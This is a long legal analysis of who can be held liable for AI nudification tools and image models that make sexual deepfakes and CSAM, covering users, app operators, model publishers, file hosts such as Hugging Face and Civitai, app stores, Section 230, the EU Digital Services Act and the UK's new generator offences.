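The closest thing to a criminal accessory case against a major AI company is in Paris. Prosecutors had been investigating X since 2025 over its algorithm and later extended the inquiry to Grok. On 7 May 2026, the Paris public prosecutor's office announced a judicial investigation (Parquet de Paris, 2026). Its subjects include complicity in possessing sexual images of minors and in distributing them as an organised group. It also covers distributing sexual deepfakes of people who have not consented.

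The prosecutor asked investigating judges to place Musk, the former X chief executive Linda Yaccarino and three companies under formal investigation. Prosecutors had summoned Musk to an interview on 20 April, but he did not attend. Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026) explains that if the five do not appear before the judges, a warrant can have the same effect as formal investigation. That status falls well short of a trial or conviction. X denies wrongdoing, and Musk called an earlier stage of the inquiry politically motivated.

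The investigation is a limited precedent for image models. It concerns the whole platform, including alleged data offences and the alleged denial of crimes against humanity. X stores and displays its users' pictures, so prosecutors could establish complicity in distributing CSAM without deciding whether supplying an image generator counts as assisting a crime.

#### Did Grok's users make the pictures?

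In *What does the law have to say about Grok, digital undressing* (2026), the law firm Mills & Reeve considers whether the person who types the request or the company that controls the software "creates" an intimate image under section 66E of the English Sexual Offences Act. This question affects every app operator. The firm points out that the user would in any case be guilty of requesting the image under section 66F.

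If the company is the creator, a prosecutor doesn't need the law on encouraging or assisting crime. But showing intention is difficult, because section 66E requires someone to create an image of another person intentionally, and no xAI employee had to read a request before Grok answered it. The operator of a site that only makes nude images of people is in a worse position, because she set up the system to make those images, even if she never learns whom they show.

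This argument does not extend to a person who only publishes weights, because the user runs the model himself and decides what it makes.

### Prosecutions of users, publishers and toolmakers

Police and prosecutors have acted against people who make these pictures and against sites that display them. In Spain, a juvenile court gave 15 schoolchildren a year's probation in 2024 over fake nudes of their classmates. The tool they used was still online, according to ABC17 News' *San Francisco goes after websites that make AI deepfake nudes*. New Jersey 101.5, citing the New Jersey complaint, identifies the tool as ClothOff. According to the complaint, there were 21 Spanish victims, aged 11 to 17.

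In September 2026 the first man convicted under the Take It Down Act received 15 years in prison. Investigators had found more than 3,000 real and AI-generated abuse images on his devices, and the case also involved threats of violence. The Act's maximum for a single publication offence is three years, so much of the sentence must come from other counts.

The same month, Manhattan's district attorney, Alvin Bragg, seized 12 websites that displayed sexual deepfakes of about 1,200 people, most of them public figures. Bragg's office believed it was the largest seizure of its kind, according to Cole (2026) in *New York Seizes 12 Celebrity Deepfake Websites*. Federal authorities had seized two similar domains in June. Bragg relied on New York's law against sexually explicit deepfakes and said he could act against any site accessible from Manhattan. The people running these sites are under investigation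 for what they published, which is a separate matter from making or supplying the software, although one person could do both.

A criminal case against someone who works in the AI industry can still be about using a tool rather than making one. Police in Utah arrested an AI company's co-founder on suspicion of sexually exploiting children, but KSL's *AI chief technology officer accused of creating deepfakes of friends and children* describes an investigation into pictures he allegedly made himself.

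There appears to be no widely reported case, in any country, in which someone who made, modified or sold a nudification tool was convicted of aiding, encouraging or assisting its users. Such a case may still exist, since the international press can easily miss a local court's decision. A toolmaker may also have been convicted of a direct offence, such as selling obscene pictures, which reporters would have had no reason to describe as complicity.

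### Why so few criminal cases against the makers?

Part of the gap exists because operators hide behind companies in other countries. A criminal court usually can't try a defendant who is absent, but a civil court can order a website closed by default judgment.

But some of the people and companies in the San Francisco case were easy for prosecutors to reach, so distance does not explain why none of them became the subject of a well-known criminal case. Tang lived in Illinois. Briver was a New Mexico company, and Sol Ecom gave an address in Los Angeles. Itai Tech had its registered office in Norwich, England, though the people responsible for the business may not have worked there.

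A better explanation for the cases involving adults is that the laws are recent. When San Francisco sued in August 2024, Congress had not yet passed the Take It Down Act, and England had not yet made it a crime to create a sexual deepfake of an adult. This explanation doesn't work for CSAM, which both countries had long prohibited.

An American prosecutor must also connect a tool to a crime. Chiu told Mantzarlis that victims can almost never tell which website generated a picture. The user may know, but he has reason to keep quiet. Shane Vogt, the New Jersey girl's lawyer, had first sued over the classmate's conduct, partly to learn what had happened. Because the claims involved federal child pornography law, people invoked their constitutional right against self-incrimination. Unlike a private lawyer, a prosecutor can offer a user immunity or a lighter sentence in return for testimony. The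 problem is smaller in England, because a supplier can be guilty under the Serious Crime Act even if the prosecution never identifies a user.

Prosecutors also have easier options. A schoolboy with fake nudes on his phone is simpler to prosecute than the company that sold him the service, and the victim often knows who he is. A city attorney can sue the company under unfair competition law and ask for the site's removal within months. San Francisco has since turned to distributors, sending letters about 13 apps to Apple and Google in July 2026 (Tate, 2026, *Apple and Google ordered by San Francisco attorney to take action*).

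The absence of convictions is therefore weak evidence that the law protects toolmakers, since no court seems to have acquitted one on the ground that supplying such a tool is lawful. The obstacles to convicting the operators with the crudest slogans look mostly practical. Prosecutors of a base developer would face legal obstacles as well, because even with full access to its staff and records they might find only general knowledge of misuse.

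### Could these theories reach someone who only publishes weights?

An app operator has customers, advertisements, prices and records of requests, while a hobbyist who uploads a model file may have none of these. The legal theories in the cases above differ greatly in how much they depend on such evidence.

| Theory | Example | What the claimant must show, roughly | Does it reach a publisher of weights? |
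|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair competition | San Francisco | A business practice that is unlawful or unfair | Possibly a company, but probably not a hobbyist |
| Breach of platform terms | CrushAI | The defendant broke rules it had accepted | Only if the publisher broke a site's rules |
| Privacy and image statutes | San Francisco | The defendant made or disclosed a picture of a real person | Not for the model file itself |
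| Product liability | ClothOff | A defective product caused harm | Possibly a commercial developer |
| Complicity | Paris | The defendant knowingly or intentionally helped with a crime | Yes, but the evidence is thinner |

Unfair competition law applies only to businesses. A company that releases a free model to attract customers to its paid services is plainly a business, but a hobbyist who gives away a LoRA may not be. San Francisco would also have to prove that the publisher aided a violation of another law, or that the release was "unfair" because its harm outweighed its benefits. Unfairness would be difficult to prove against a general model with millions of lawful users. An injunction would also achieve less than it would against a website, because the city can ask a domain registrar to disable a website, but nobody can disable copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

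A base developer whose licence forbids fake nudes could sue a fine-tuner or app operator for breach of terms if they used its model to make them, much as Meta sued an advertiser. The developer would have to find the defendant first, and a court might award little money. But suing would give the developer good evidence that it was serious about the ban.

Image statutes apply to pictures, and a file of weights is not a picture in the ordinary sense. But fine-tuners often post sample images with their uploads. If a man publishes a LoRA of a real woman and displays a fake nude of her to show how well it works, he has shared an intimate image himself. In England he can be guilty of the sharing offence regardless of what his users did, and the sample is strong evidence of what he expected them to do with the file.

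Product liability depends less on the defendant's purpose than the other theories do, so a company that sounds careful but releases a badly protected model might be liable under it. The claimant would argue that a safer design was available, using evidence such as the comparison between the first two versions of Stable Diffusion. The developer would reply that American product liability generally applies to commercial suppliers, that a free file may not be a product, and that a fine-tuner changed the file before it did any harm. A successful claim would establish that the developer should pay compensation, but not that it had the state of mind required for a crime.

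Some plaintiffs are already suing other kinds of AI company. The defendants in an Arizona civil case, *Complaint and Petition for Damages*, include AI ModelForge, Fal and three individuals. Plaintiffs have an obvious reason to add companies like these, which are easier to find than an anonymous user and more likely to be able to pay.

Complicity is legally the easiest theory to apply to a fine-tuner who publishes a model without running a business, since none of the rules on helping crime requires the helper to have customers or make money. But without slogans or sales records, a prosecutor would have to rely on the file's name and description, the choice of training pictures, the samples, and the publisher's conversations with users. Calling the file a way to undress any woman can be nearly as damaging as a nudification site's advertising. If the fine-tuner uploads an unlabelled file and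 never answers a message, there may be almost no evidence to show a jury except what the model does.

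## Hosts of model files: knowledge, notice and removal

A fine-tuner who uploads an unlabelled file and never answers messages may leave prosecutors with almost no evidence. The site hosting the file often has more, because it receives complaints, displays comments and counts downloads. But the host did not make the file and usually doesn't know what it does when it is uploaded. The main complaint against a host is that it could have stopped supplying the file and didn't, whereas a base developer cannot withdraw weights that are already on thousands of home computers.

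In *Moderating model marketplaces*, Gorwa and Veale (2024) explain why models are harder to moderate than photographs or posts. A model can contain unlawful material, because some models memorise pictures from their training data. It is also a tool, and a moderator can't tell from inspecting it what people will do with it.

### From complaint to decision

Gorwa and Veale describe an early dispute at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models of every kind. In 2022 the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher uploaded a language model he had trained on posts from a message board notorious for far-right hate. Other users objected on the model's discussion page. Three days after the upload, the chief executive criticised the experiment but suggested that the model could stay if Kilcher added warnings and made it harder for novices to run. Staff later blocked access completely. The company had no content policy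 for such a case, so staff improvised the procedure.

A host's criminal liability depends on how much it knows at each stage. Suppose the hobbyist in the invented case uploads his LoRA for undressing people in photographs.

| Stage | What the host knows | Likely legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| Software stores the upload automatically | Nothing about this file | The host supplies a tool without a guilty state of mind |
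| A charity complains that the site is full of nudification models | Such files exist somewhere on the site | Usually not enough |
| A victim sends a link to the file and explains what it does | Someone has made a specific allegation that staff can check | May count as knowledge if the page makes the purpose obvious |
| A moderator opens the page and confirms the allegation | What the file is for | Knowledge |
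| The host removes the file that day | What the file was for | Any protection for hosts normally continues |
| The host leaves the file up | What the file is for | The host knowingly supplies every later copy |

If 400 people download the file before the moderator's review and 250 afterwards, a prosecutor would concentrate on the 250.

A general complaint and a link to a specific model differ in practice as well as in law. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reports that when Hugging Face was asked about models of teenage celebrities, it asked people to report specific content and did not say whether it looked for such models itself. Transformer then sent the company links to the models, so it could no longer say it didn't know which ones were at issue.

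A host that leaves a file up may argue that it has only failed to act. American courts would have some sympathy, since the Supreme Court was reluctant in the Twitter case to treat inaction as assistance. The argument is weaker in England. The host's servers send a new copy to each downloader, and after the review they do so because somebody decided to keep the file available. Under the Serious Crime Act, failing to take reasonable steps to discharge a duty can also count as an act of assistance, so a statutory duty to remove the file would help the prosecution.

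A host can know what a file does without believing that someone will commit a crime with it. Knowing that a tool undresses people in photographs comes close to having that belief, but a host could know everything about a LoRA that draws an actress without expecting any particular crime.

### Section 230 and federal crime

In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. Telling the service about harmful content does not remove this protection. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), an anonymous user had posted advertisements for offensive T-shirts about the Oklahoma City bombing with Kenneth Zeran's phone number. Zeran complained to AOL and later sued it for acting too slowly. A federal appeals court held that AOL was immune despite his complaints.

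The protection does not apply to federal criminal law. A host that ignores a detailed notice about a nudification model may therefore be immune from the victim's lawsuit but not from a federal prosecution. Such a prosecution would usually be difficult, because the prosecutor has to prove intent, and ignoring a notice usually shows only indifference.

Section 230 restricts state prosecutors more than federal ones, because it overrides inconsistent state law. In 2016 a California judge dismissed state pimping charges against the executives of Backpage, largely for this reason. The federal case came two years later. A New York prosecutor who charged a host with criminal facilitation would face the same objection.

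Section 230 also protects a host only for information that someone else provided. A host that only stores a LoRA has a strong claim to immunity. If the host runs the LoRA on its own computers and delivers a fake nude, a victim can argue that the host helped create the picture. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), a federal appeals court denied immunity where a website had contributed materially to what made the content unlawful. The host would reply that it supplied only computing power and that the uploader and the user made all the choices that mattered.

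Rosenfeld and Myers (2025), in *2025 Take It Down Act*, explain that the statute also requires services that host users' content to remove intimate pictures published without the subject's consent. A covered service has 48 hours to do so after a valid request. The duty applies to pictures, so it can cover a fake nude that a fine-tuner posts as a sample, but not the LoRA posted with it.

### The EU's Digital Services Act

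Under Article 6 of the Digital Services Act, a host is not liable for illegal information that a user has stored if the host has no actual knowledge of it, or if it acts quickly to remove or block the information once it knows. In a criminal case, a host can lose this protection only if it had actual knowledge, but in a claim for damages it can also lose it by being aware of facts that make the illegality apparent.

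Article 16 requires hosts to accept electronic notices. A notice counts as giving the host knowledge of a particular item if a diligent host could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination. A notice linking to a page advertising a model that can undress any woman probably meets that test. A notice that links to an unlabelled file and says somebody's former boyfriend misused it probably doesn't, because the host can't tell from the page whether the file itself is unlawful or the man used an ordinary file unlawfully.

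The EU's Court of Justice took a similar approach in *YouTube and Cyando* (2021), a copyright case under an earlier version of the hosting rule. It held that the knowledge that can end a platform's protection must concern specific illegal content, and that knowing in general terms that some users share illegal material is not enough.

It has been harder to determine whether a model file is itself illegal content, since the Act refers to information that breaks the law in itself or in relation to an activity. The EU's ban on AI systems for nudification now covers nudification apps, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. This should make the question easier to answer for model files whose only function is nudification.

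The Act sets no fixed deadline for removal. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) criticises this and contrasts it with 48-hour rules in the United States and the United Kingdom. The paper's audit found that about one in six women in the European Parliament were depicted in or associated with deepfake pornography. It argues that hosts and app stores should have their own duties to prevent abuse.

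A host that loses the protection of Article 6 is not automatically guilty. In Germany, for example, the prosecutor would still have to prove intentional assistance under section 27 and address the rules on neutral help.

### What an English host has to know

Parliament gave hosts specific protection when it created offences aimed at image generators. *Crime and Policing Act 2026, Section 99* (2026), in force since 29 June 2026, added the rule for generators of fake intimate images, section 66K(5), to the Sexual Offences Act 2003. *Crime and Policing Act 2026, Section 72* (2026) adds a matching rule for CSAM generators, section 46B(6), which had not come into force by July 2026.

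Under both rules, an internet service does not commit the new offence by storing a file that a user provided, as long as:

- the user was not acting under the service's authority or control;
- the service did not know what the file was when the user provided it; and
- on learning what it was, the service promptly removed it or disabled access.

The word "know" makes this protection broader than the defence for other suppliers of CSAM generators. A host that has cause to suspect what a file is, but doesn't know, is still protected, whereas someone who passes such a file to a friend has to prove that he neither knew nor had cause to suspect what it was.

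That advantage depends on whether "storing" a file includes offering it for download. A prosecutor could argue that it doesn't, because offering a download is supplying the file. The host has the better argument, because a service that stored files without letting anyone reach them would hardly need the protection, and the requirement to disable access makes sense only if people already had access.

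Neither rule mentions the general offences of encouraging or assisting crime. A host charged under section 45 or 46 of the Serious Crime Act would therefore have to argue that it lacked the required belief or acted reasonably. The result should usually be the same, because a host that doesn't know what a file does will rarely believe that the file will assist a crime.

### Files with misleading names

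Suppose the hobbyist calls his file "Portrait helper 3" and describes it as a tool for better lighting. Having the file on its server does not mean the host knows what the file is for. A comment may reveal the purpose, but the host does not know it until an employee reads the comment.

A file's name stops mattering once the host's staff have learned from another source what the file is for. Sample pictures, a user's report or a match with a file the host removed earlier could each be enough. The host has to know the file's purpose, but it needn't know that the law calls the file a generator of purported intimate images, since ignorance of the law is generally no excuse.

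Checking a model file is not always easy. Staff can compare a new upload's digital fingerprint with those of banned files, but an altered copy won't match. They can test a suspected nudification model on pictures of invented adults, but running a suspected CSAM model risks creating illegal images. Model creators may not be able to help either. In *Policy or Community?*, Kang, Lin and Hwang (2026) interviewed 19 creators of image models, who generally supported rules against explicit harm but said there was no clear way to verify that a model was safe.

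A host whose small moderation team misses a file has only failed to find out about it. Telling staff not to open files in a category that attracts complaints is much more damaging to the host, because it is a deliberate step to avoid knowing.

### Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the Stanford study

The best-known model to disappear from a host is Stable Diffusion 1.5, a general image model created by the company Runway. In December 2023, researchers at Stanford University reported that LAION-5B, a public dataset used to train Stable Diffusion 1.5 and other models, included hundreds of known CSAM images. According to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, the researchers mainly compared digital fingerprints of the pictures with databases of known abuse images. They did not view the material, and a Canadian child-protection centre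 confirmed matches where it could.

The finding is stronger evidence about the dataset than about what the model learned from it. According to the Stanford paper, quoted by the technology news site 404 Media, the images did not necessarily have a drastic effect on a model that could already combine the concepts of children and sexual activity, but they probably had some influence. David Thiel, who wrote the paper, told Fortune (2023) that legitimate platforms could stop offering the older versions of Stable Diffusion, particularly those that had no safeguards and were often used for abuse.

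Hugging Face offered version 1.5 for another eight months. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024), people downloaded it from the site more than six million times in one month. When the writers asked why it was still there, a spokeswoman said that the company did not tolerate CSAM and encouraged people to use a safer version. Shortly afterwards, the model was no longer available on the site.

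The writers credited their questions with the model's removal, but Hugging Face told them that it had not removed the model. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that Runway removed it and called this a "planned deprecation" of research models it no longer maintained. The timing makes the writers' explanation plausible. Whatever the reason, the case is poor evidence of what a host will do after a notice, because the uploader acted first.

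Civitai, a site for sharing image models, kept hosting the model and hundreds of derivatives. It told the writers that it did not know what data the developers had used for training and would act only on evidence of misuse. Its claim not to know was weak by then, since the Stanford findings had been public for months. But the training data was never the most important point for a charge of assisting crime. Abuse images in the data make a release look irresponsible and may make a model better at depicting abuse, but they don't show that any particular downloader will offend. Evidence of misuse comes closer to showing that, although there will be some for nearly every popular image model.

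### Civitai and the payment companies

Civitai removed its models of real people only after its payment processors became involved. In early 2025, their pressure led it to ban several kinds of extreme content, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. Civitai also stopped users from earning money from content depicting real people and made that content harder to find.

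Civitai went further on 22 May, when its *Policy Update* (2025) announced the removal of every model and image of a real person, including innocent ones. It said that specialist payment partners required the change before talks could continue, and that the site had to finish it that week. According to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*, the company also cited new regulation in the United States and Europe. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reports that a competitor, Tensor.Art, "temporarily" restricted pornographic and celebrity models under similar pressure.

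In July a base-model developer had a similar effect. Stability AI changed its terms to forbid sexually explicit output, and Civitai announced in *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025) that it would withdraw the company's core models from its own image generator. A licence can evidently influence a business that depends on it, even if nobody can enforce it against people running the models at home.

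These removals did not delete the copies that people already had. Hawkins and colleagues had counted almost 15 million downloads of models depicting real people, and Civitai's notice said that uploaders could still access their own files for a short period. People can also share models privately. Twelve of the 19 creators interviewed by Kang and colleagues did so in private chat groups, mostly with models of harmless subjects such as anime characters.

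A prosecutor could use Civitai's ban on models of real people to show that the company had been able to remove them all along. The ban would not prove that the company had known about crimes, because models of real people also have lawful uses, and the ban covered those too.

### Apple, Google and California's AB 621

In letters to Apple and Google in July 2026, San Francisco's city attorney treated app stores much like other hosts. He identified eight apps in Apple's store and five in Google's, and accused the companies of "aiding and abetting" the spread of non-consensual images. TechSpot reports that he gave them 28 days to explain how they would comply, and asked them to stop processing payments for the developers and to check regularly for replacement apps.

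Google said it had removed all five apps. According to Tate's report, Apple told Engadget that it had removed three and was in contact with the developers of four others, which had to fix violations or face removal. Both companies said their rules already prohibited such apps.

The letters focused on money. Malwarebytes' *AI nudify apps spark legal scrutiny of Apple and Google’s profits* (2026) reads this as a way around Section 230, which courts have often applied to app stores. A store that processes a payment and keeps a share does more than display another company's product. This argument is reasonable but untested. Apple and Google could answer that they process payments the same way for every app, and that this kind of neutral treatment helped the defendants in the Twitter case.

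The city could also rely on California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 621* (2025), usually called AB 621, which allows civil claims against anyone who "knowingly facilitates or recklessly aids or abets" the creation and disclosure of sexual deepfakes. It contains a notice procedure for companies that supply a "deepfake pornography service", meaning a website, app or other service whose primary purpose is to create such material:

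1. A victim or public prosecutor sends evidence that the company's services enable the site or app to keep operating. The notice must name the site or app, describe what the company provides and include contact details.
2. The company has 30 days to take all necessary steps to stop, unless a court allows longer for a police investigation.
3. If it fails to do so, the court presumes that it facilitated or aided the violations.

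A public prosecutor can seek $25,000 per violation, or $50,000 if the company acted with malice, without proving that a victim suffered actual harm. According to the letters, both companies had been on notice about their payment processing for almost a year (InternetUA, *Apple та Google мають видаляти додатки для оголення зображень людей*, 2026, summarizing TechCrunch's reporting).

The definition could cause the city trouble because the apps mostly presented themselves as face-swapping tools, and a judge might not accept that their primary purpose was pornographic. According to TechSpot, researchers at Cornell and Georgetown tested 155 face-swap apps and found that 70% let users put a face on a nude picture without any technical safeguard. None openly advertised itself as a nudification app. AB 621 also gives way to Section 230, so a company can rely on federal immunity even after ignoring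 a notice.

The law is awkward to apply to hosts of model files. A LoRA is a file and may not count as a "service". And if a nudification site downloaded the LoRA last year, deleting the host's copy does not stop the site operating. But if the site sends its customers' photographs to a model running in the host's cloud, the host does enable the site's continued operation, and can end it by closing an account.

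No lawsuit against Apple or Google appears to have followed by early December 2026. In *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps*, Sherman (2026) notes that Apple rewrote its guidelines in October to ban nudification apps that pose as ordinary photo editors. Sherman, who campaigns for legal action against the stores, calls the change a minimum because Apple's policies already prohibited such apps. She cites a later Wired investigation that found more than 400 apps capable of producing deepfakes.

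### Hugging Face after the eSafety warnings

Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, got Hugging Face to change its terms without going to court. eSafety announced the change in November 2025, which followed warnings that Australians had downloaded models from the site and used them to make CSAM, including pictures of real children. The new terms require all account holders to take steps to prevent misuse of the models they upload. If Hugging Face learns of a breach, it must enforce the terms, and eSafety can seek penalties of up to A$49.5 million if it doesn't. eSafety's *LOG 187 Document Set* (2026) lists the change among the results of its regulatory work and describes it as a duty on users who upload "powerful models".

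GitHub does not accept that such duties suit it. According to eSafety's *Log 200 Document Set* (2026), it told the regulator that its limits on file size and bandwidth make it a poor place to store models, though users can share parts of them. That is a fair point about weights, but it is less persuasive for a small program that turns someone else's weights into a nudification tool.

Eight months after the change at Hugging Face, the European non-profit AI Forensics examined the site's Spaces, small applications that users build and the company runs in its cloud. Seven of the nine most popular image-editing tools produced a topless picture of a woman in response to a plain request, according to Stan's *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (2026). The researchers also built their own Spaces to see what people asked for. *Unmoderated by Design* (AI Forensics, 2026)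 reports that 73% of the requests were sexual and that 83% of those, or about 61% of all requests, sought to undress or otherwise sexualise a person. Only 3% of the Spaces AI Forensics audited showed any sign of moderation.

These figures describe the tools the researchers tested and built, not Hugging Face as a whole. In the full report, *Unmoderated by Design*, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) state that they relied partly on a language model to classify results and that they make no legal accusation. Still, the audit suggests that the new terms had changed little for these tools. It also put the company on notice about a service it runs on its own machines, where it is closer to an app operator than to a library.

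Officials responded quickly. Brandstätter (2026) reports in *Hugging Face on EU radar over alleged AI-generated sexual abuse content* that the European Commission was examining the findings. Loupia (2026) reports in *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* that France's high commissioner for children referred the matter to the Commission, the police reporting service Pharos and the media regulator Arcom. The US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) published a letter in which a senator asked what review Hugging Face carried out before a Space became public.

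### Does moderation prove knowledge or good faith?

The senator's question is awkward for any host. Staff who reviewed a tool before it went online may have known what it did, while a host that didn't review it looks careless but can more easily deny knowledge.

Two American decisions in the 1990s gave online services a reason not to review what they hosted. In *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), a court found a service not liable for a defamatory newsletter that it had not reviewed. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), another court treated a service as a publisher because it screened its message boards. Congress passed Section 230 partly to reverse the second decision, and protected services that remove objectionable material in good faith. Similarly, under Article 7 of the Digital Services Act, a host does not lose its protection merely because it voluntarily looks for illegal content in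 good faith.

Neither provision makes a host's records inadmissible in a criminal trial, so prosecutors could still use them to argue that the host had the required knowledge. A company that has deleted 900 nudification models knows how uploaders disguise them and that more will arrive. If its own tests suggest that it catches 90% of them, and so that about 100 remain, it can be practically certain that it is still supplying some.

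But the company doesn't know which files these are, and the English protections for hosts depend on whether the host knows about the particular file. Under the Serious Crime Act, a prosecutor could try to argue that the estimate shows the company believed some user would offend. The company would have a strong defence that it acted reasonably, since the estimate exists only because it was trying to find the files. If it could be convicted on that evidence, a competitor that never looked for such files would be better off.

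How moderators act on their knowledge matters more than the knowledge itself. A host that tells an uploader to delete "undress anyone" from his description, and keeps offering the file, is doing what Backpage's staff did with advertisements. Deleting the file is evidence of good faith even if the host acted only because a payment company insisted, since the test in criminal law is whether the host meant to help offenders, whatever its reasons for stopping. The good-faith argument fails for a file that a moderator recognised as a nudification tool and decided to leave up.

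## Offences aimed at the tool itself

A host that knowingly keeps a nudification model online may avoid liability under the general law, because a prosecutor has to prove what the host believed its users would do or intended them to do. The UK's Crime and Policing Act 2026 removes much of that difficulty by making it a crime to make or supply certain image generators, whether or not anyone uses them. Section 72 covers generators of CSAM, and section 99 covers generators of fake intimate pictures of adults, including most nudification tools.

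Section 99 has been in force since 29 June 2026. *Deepfakes to Deletion Orders* (2026), a summary by the law firm Kingsley Napley, gives that date for the whole *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, but in late August the Act's official text still marked section 72 as "prospective", meaning not yet in force. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gave police guidance on section 99 in October. There appear to be no reported charges under either section.

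### Section 72: generators of CSAM

Under section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, a person commits an offence by making or adapting a thing "for use for creating, or facilitating the creation of, CSA images". Possessing, supplying or offering to supply such a thing is also an offence. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. "CSA images" include realistic pictures and most of the non-photographic images of children that are already illegal to possess.

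A "thing" can be a program, information in electronic form or a service. A LoRA is clearly information in electronic form, and it can facilitate the creation of a picture even though it needs a base model. The government added services to the definition in March 2026. The Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones welcomed this in debate because modern AI often runs in the cloud and not on a user's hard drive (Hansard, *Report (2nd Day)*, 2026).

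Someone who possesses or supplies a generator has a defence if he proves that he neither knew nor had cause to suspect what it was. Someone who only possesses one also has a defence if he proves that he received it without asking for it and did not keep it for an unreasonable time.

A person who makes or adapts a generator can't use either defence for doing so, and the section doesn't specify what mental state the offence requires. A court could decide that he must have intended the generator to be used for creating CSAM, or that it is enough if the generator is objectively suited to that use. The first reading is better because English courts presume that a serious offence requires a guilty mind unless Parliament has clearly ruled that out. That reading also explains why the maker has no defence of ignorance, because he wouldn't need one if the prosecution already had to prove his purpose.

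### Section 99: what would a reasonable person think?

Section 99 makes it an offence to make, adapt, supply or offer to supply a generator of "purported intimate images". The maximum sentence is three years. The term has the same meaning as in the offence of creating a sexual deepfake, so pictures of invented adults don't count.

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* sets out how to decide what a tool is for. The test is whether "a reasonable person (having regard to all the circumstances)" would consider that the defendant made or supplied it for the prohibited use. A fine-tuner who sincerely regards his file as an aid to figure drawing can therefore be guilty if the sample pictures, the description and his replies to users would lead a reasonable person to disagree. The test can also help a defendant. If someone publishes an ordinary portrait model and privately hopes that men will abuse it,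 a reasonable person may still think it is for portraits. Section 44 of the Serious Crime Act would then suit the case better, because it depends on his actual intention.

The prosecution does not have to prove anything about consent. Hanson and Levitt (2026) explained on behalf of the government, in *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies*, that the offence covers all intimate image generators, including AI models, even if people use them only for consensual pictures. Anyone who supplies two adults with a tool for making fake nudes of each other has to rely on a defence, even though the adults may lawfully make the images.

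The ministers wrote that the ban would target people and companies who design and supply these tools and profit from them. But the offence does not require profit, so it covers a hobbyist who gives away a nudification LoRA. It also covers someone who trains one at home and never shares it, because making the tool is enough. If he uses it once on a photograph of a colleague, he faces up to six months in prison for making the picture and up to three years for making the tool.

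#### Why possession is not an offence

The House of Lords voted to make possessing a nudification tool a crime as well, but the government rejected the change. In Hansard's *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026), the policing minister Sarah Jones argued that a possession offence would make no meaningful difference, partly because people use many of these tools online without possessing them.

That description fits nudification websites but not open-weight models, which people download and keep. Someone who possesses nudification LoRAs made by other people commits no offence under section 99 unless they adapt, supply or offer one. Possessing CSAM generators, however, is itself an offence under section 72.

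Jones also pointed out that once the section 99 offence is in force, the Online Safety Act requires social media services to take down content that supplies nudification tools, and search engines to make links to them less visible. These duties may affect more people than prosecutions do, since a regulator can deal with a service without finding an anonymous uploader.

### Compared with encouraging or assisting

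| | Serious Crime Act, sections 44 to 46 | Section 72 | Section 99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Any act capable of encouraging or assisting a crime | Making, adapting, possessing, supplying or offering | Making, adapting, supplying or offering |
| State of mind about a later crime | Intention to assist it, or belief that it will happen | None | None |
| What the tool is for | Useful evidence, but not an element | Creating CSAM | Creating fake intimate images, as a reasonable person would see it |
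| Lack of consent, for adult images | The supplier must at least have seen the risk | Not applicable | Relevant only to the defence |
| Main defence | Acting reasonably | No knowledge or cause to suspect, for possession and supply | Taking all reasonable steps to prevent non-consensual use |
| Maximum sentence | The same as for the user's crime | Five years | Three years |

The second row matters most for models that people download anonymously. A prosecutor using section 99 doesn't need to estimate how many downloaders will offend, or ask whether near certainty that some of them will counts as belief. A fine-tuner who uploads a file called "undress anyone" has committed the offence even if the police seize it before anyone downloads it.

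For tools that make deepfakes of adults, the new offence also carries a much higher sentence. The maximum is three years under section 99, compared with six months for assisting the creation of a deepfake. For CSAM, the older offence carries the higher maximum. Assisting someone to make an indecent pseudo-photograph of a child carries up to ten years, the same as making one, compared with five years under section 72. A prosecutor with strong evidence of a supplier's belief may therefore still prefer the older offence in CSAM cases.

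The general law can also reach further abroad than sections 72 and 99. Those sections apply to acts in other countries by UK nationals and by companies formed under UK law. Under the general law, a foreigner can be guilty of assisting a crime that he believes might take place in England, but neither section has an equivalent rule. A prosecutor pursuing a Californian company under section 99 would have to argue that it supplied the tool in England, perhaps because customers there downloaded it.

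Directors and managers can be personally guilty if a company commits either new offence with their consent or connivance. Kingsley Napley also points to section 250, which makes a company liable when a senior manager commits any offence while acting within their actual or apparent authority. Section 250 also covers offences under the Serious Crime Act, so it should make it easier to attribute a manager's belief to a base developer.

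### Three models

#### A general base model

A company that trains a model on all kinds of pictures and advertises it to designers has not made it for creating CSAM or fake nudes, even if it can produce both, because a reasonable person would say that the model is for making pictures in general.

In its factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, the government addresses whether section 72 will punish developers for other people's misuse and says, "This offence will not criminalise AI developers." The intended targets are offenders who optimise models to make CSAM. Taken literally, the government's answer is too broad, because a developer who optimises a model for that purpose is also an offender. But it correctly describes the position of an ordinary base-model developer.

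Marketing can change the result under section 99. If the company's own advertisements show images of celebrities altered to remove their clothes, a reasonable person may conclude that the company supplies the model for that use, even if the model can also generate many harmless images, such as landscapes.

#### A nudification LoRA

Section 99 most clearly covers the hobbyist in the invented case, who trained a LoRA to undress people in photographs and described it that way. Telling users to obtain permission doesn't exempt him, since a tool for making consensual fake nudes is still a generator. If he uploaded the file before the offence existed, he is not guilty of making or supplying it then, but keeping it available today is probably an offer to supply it.

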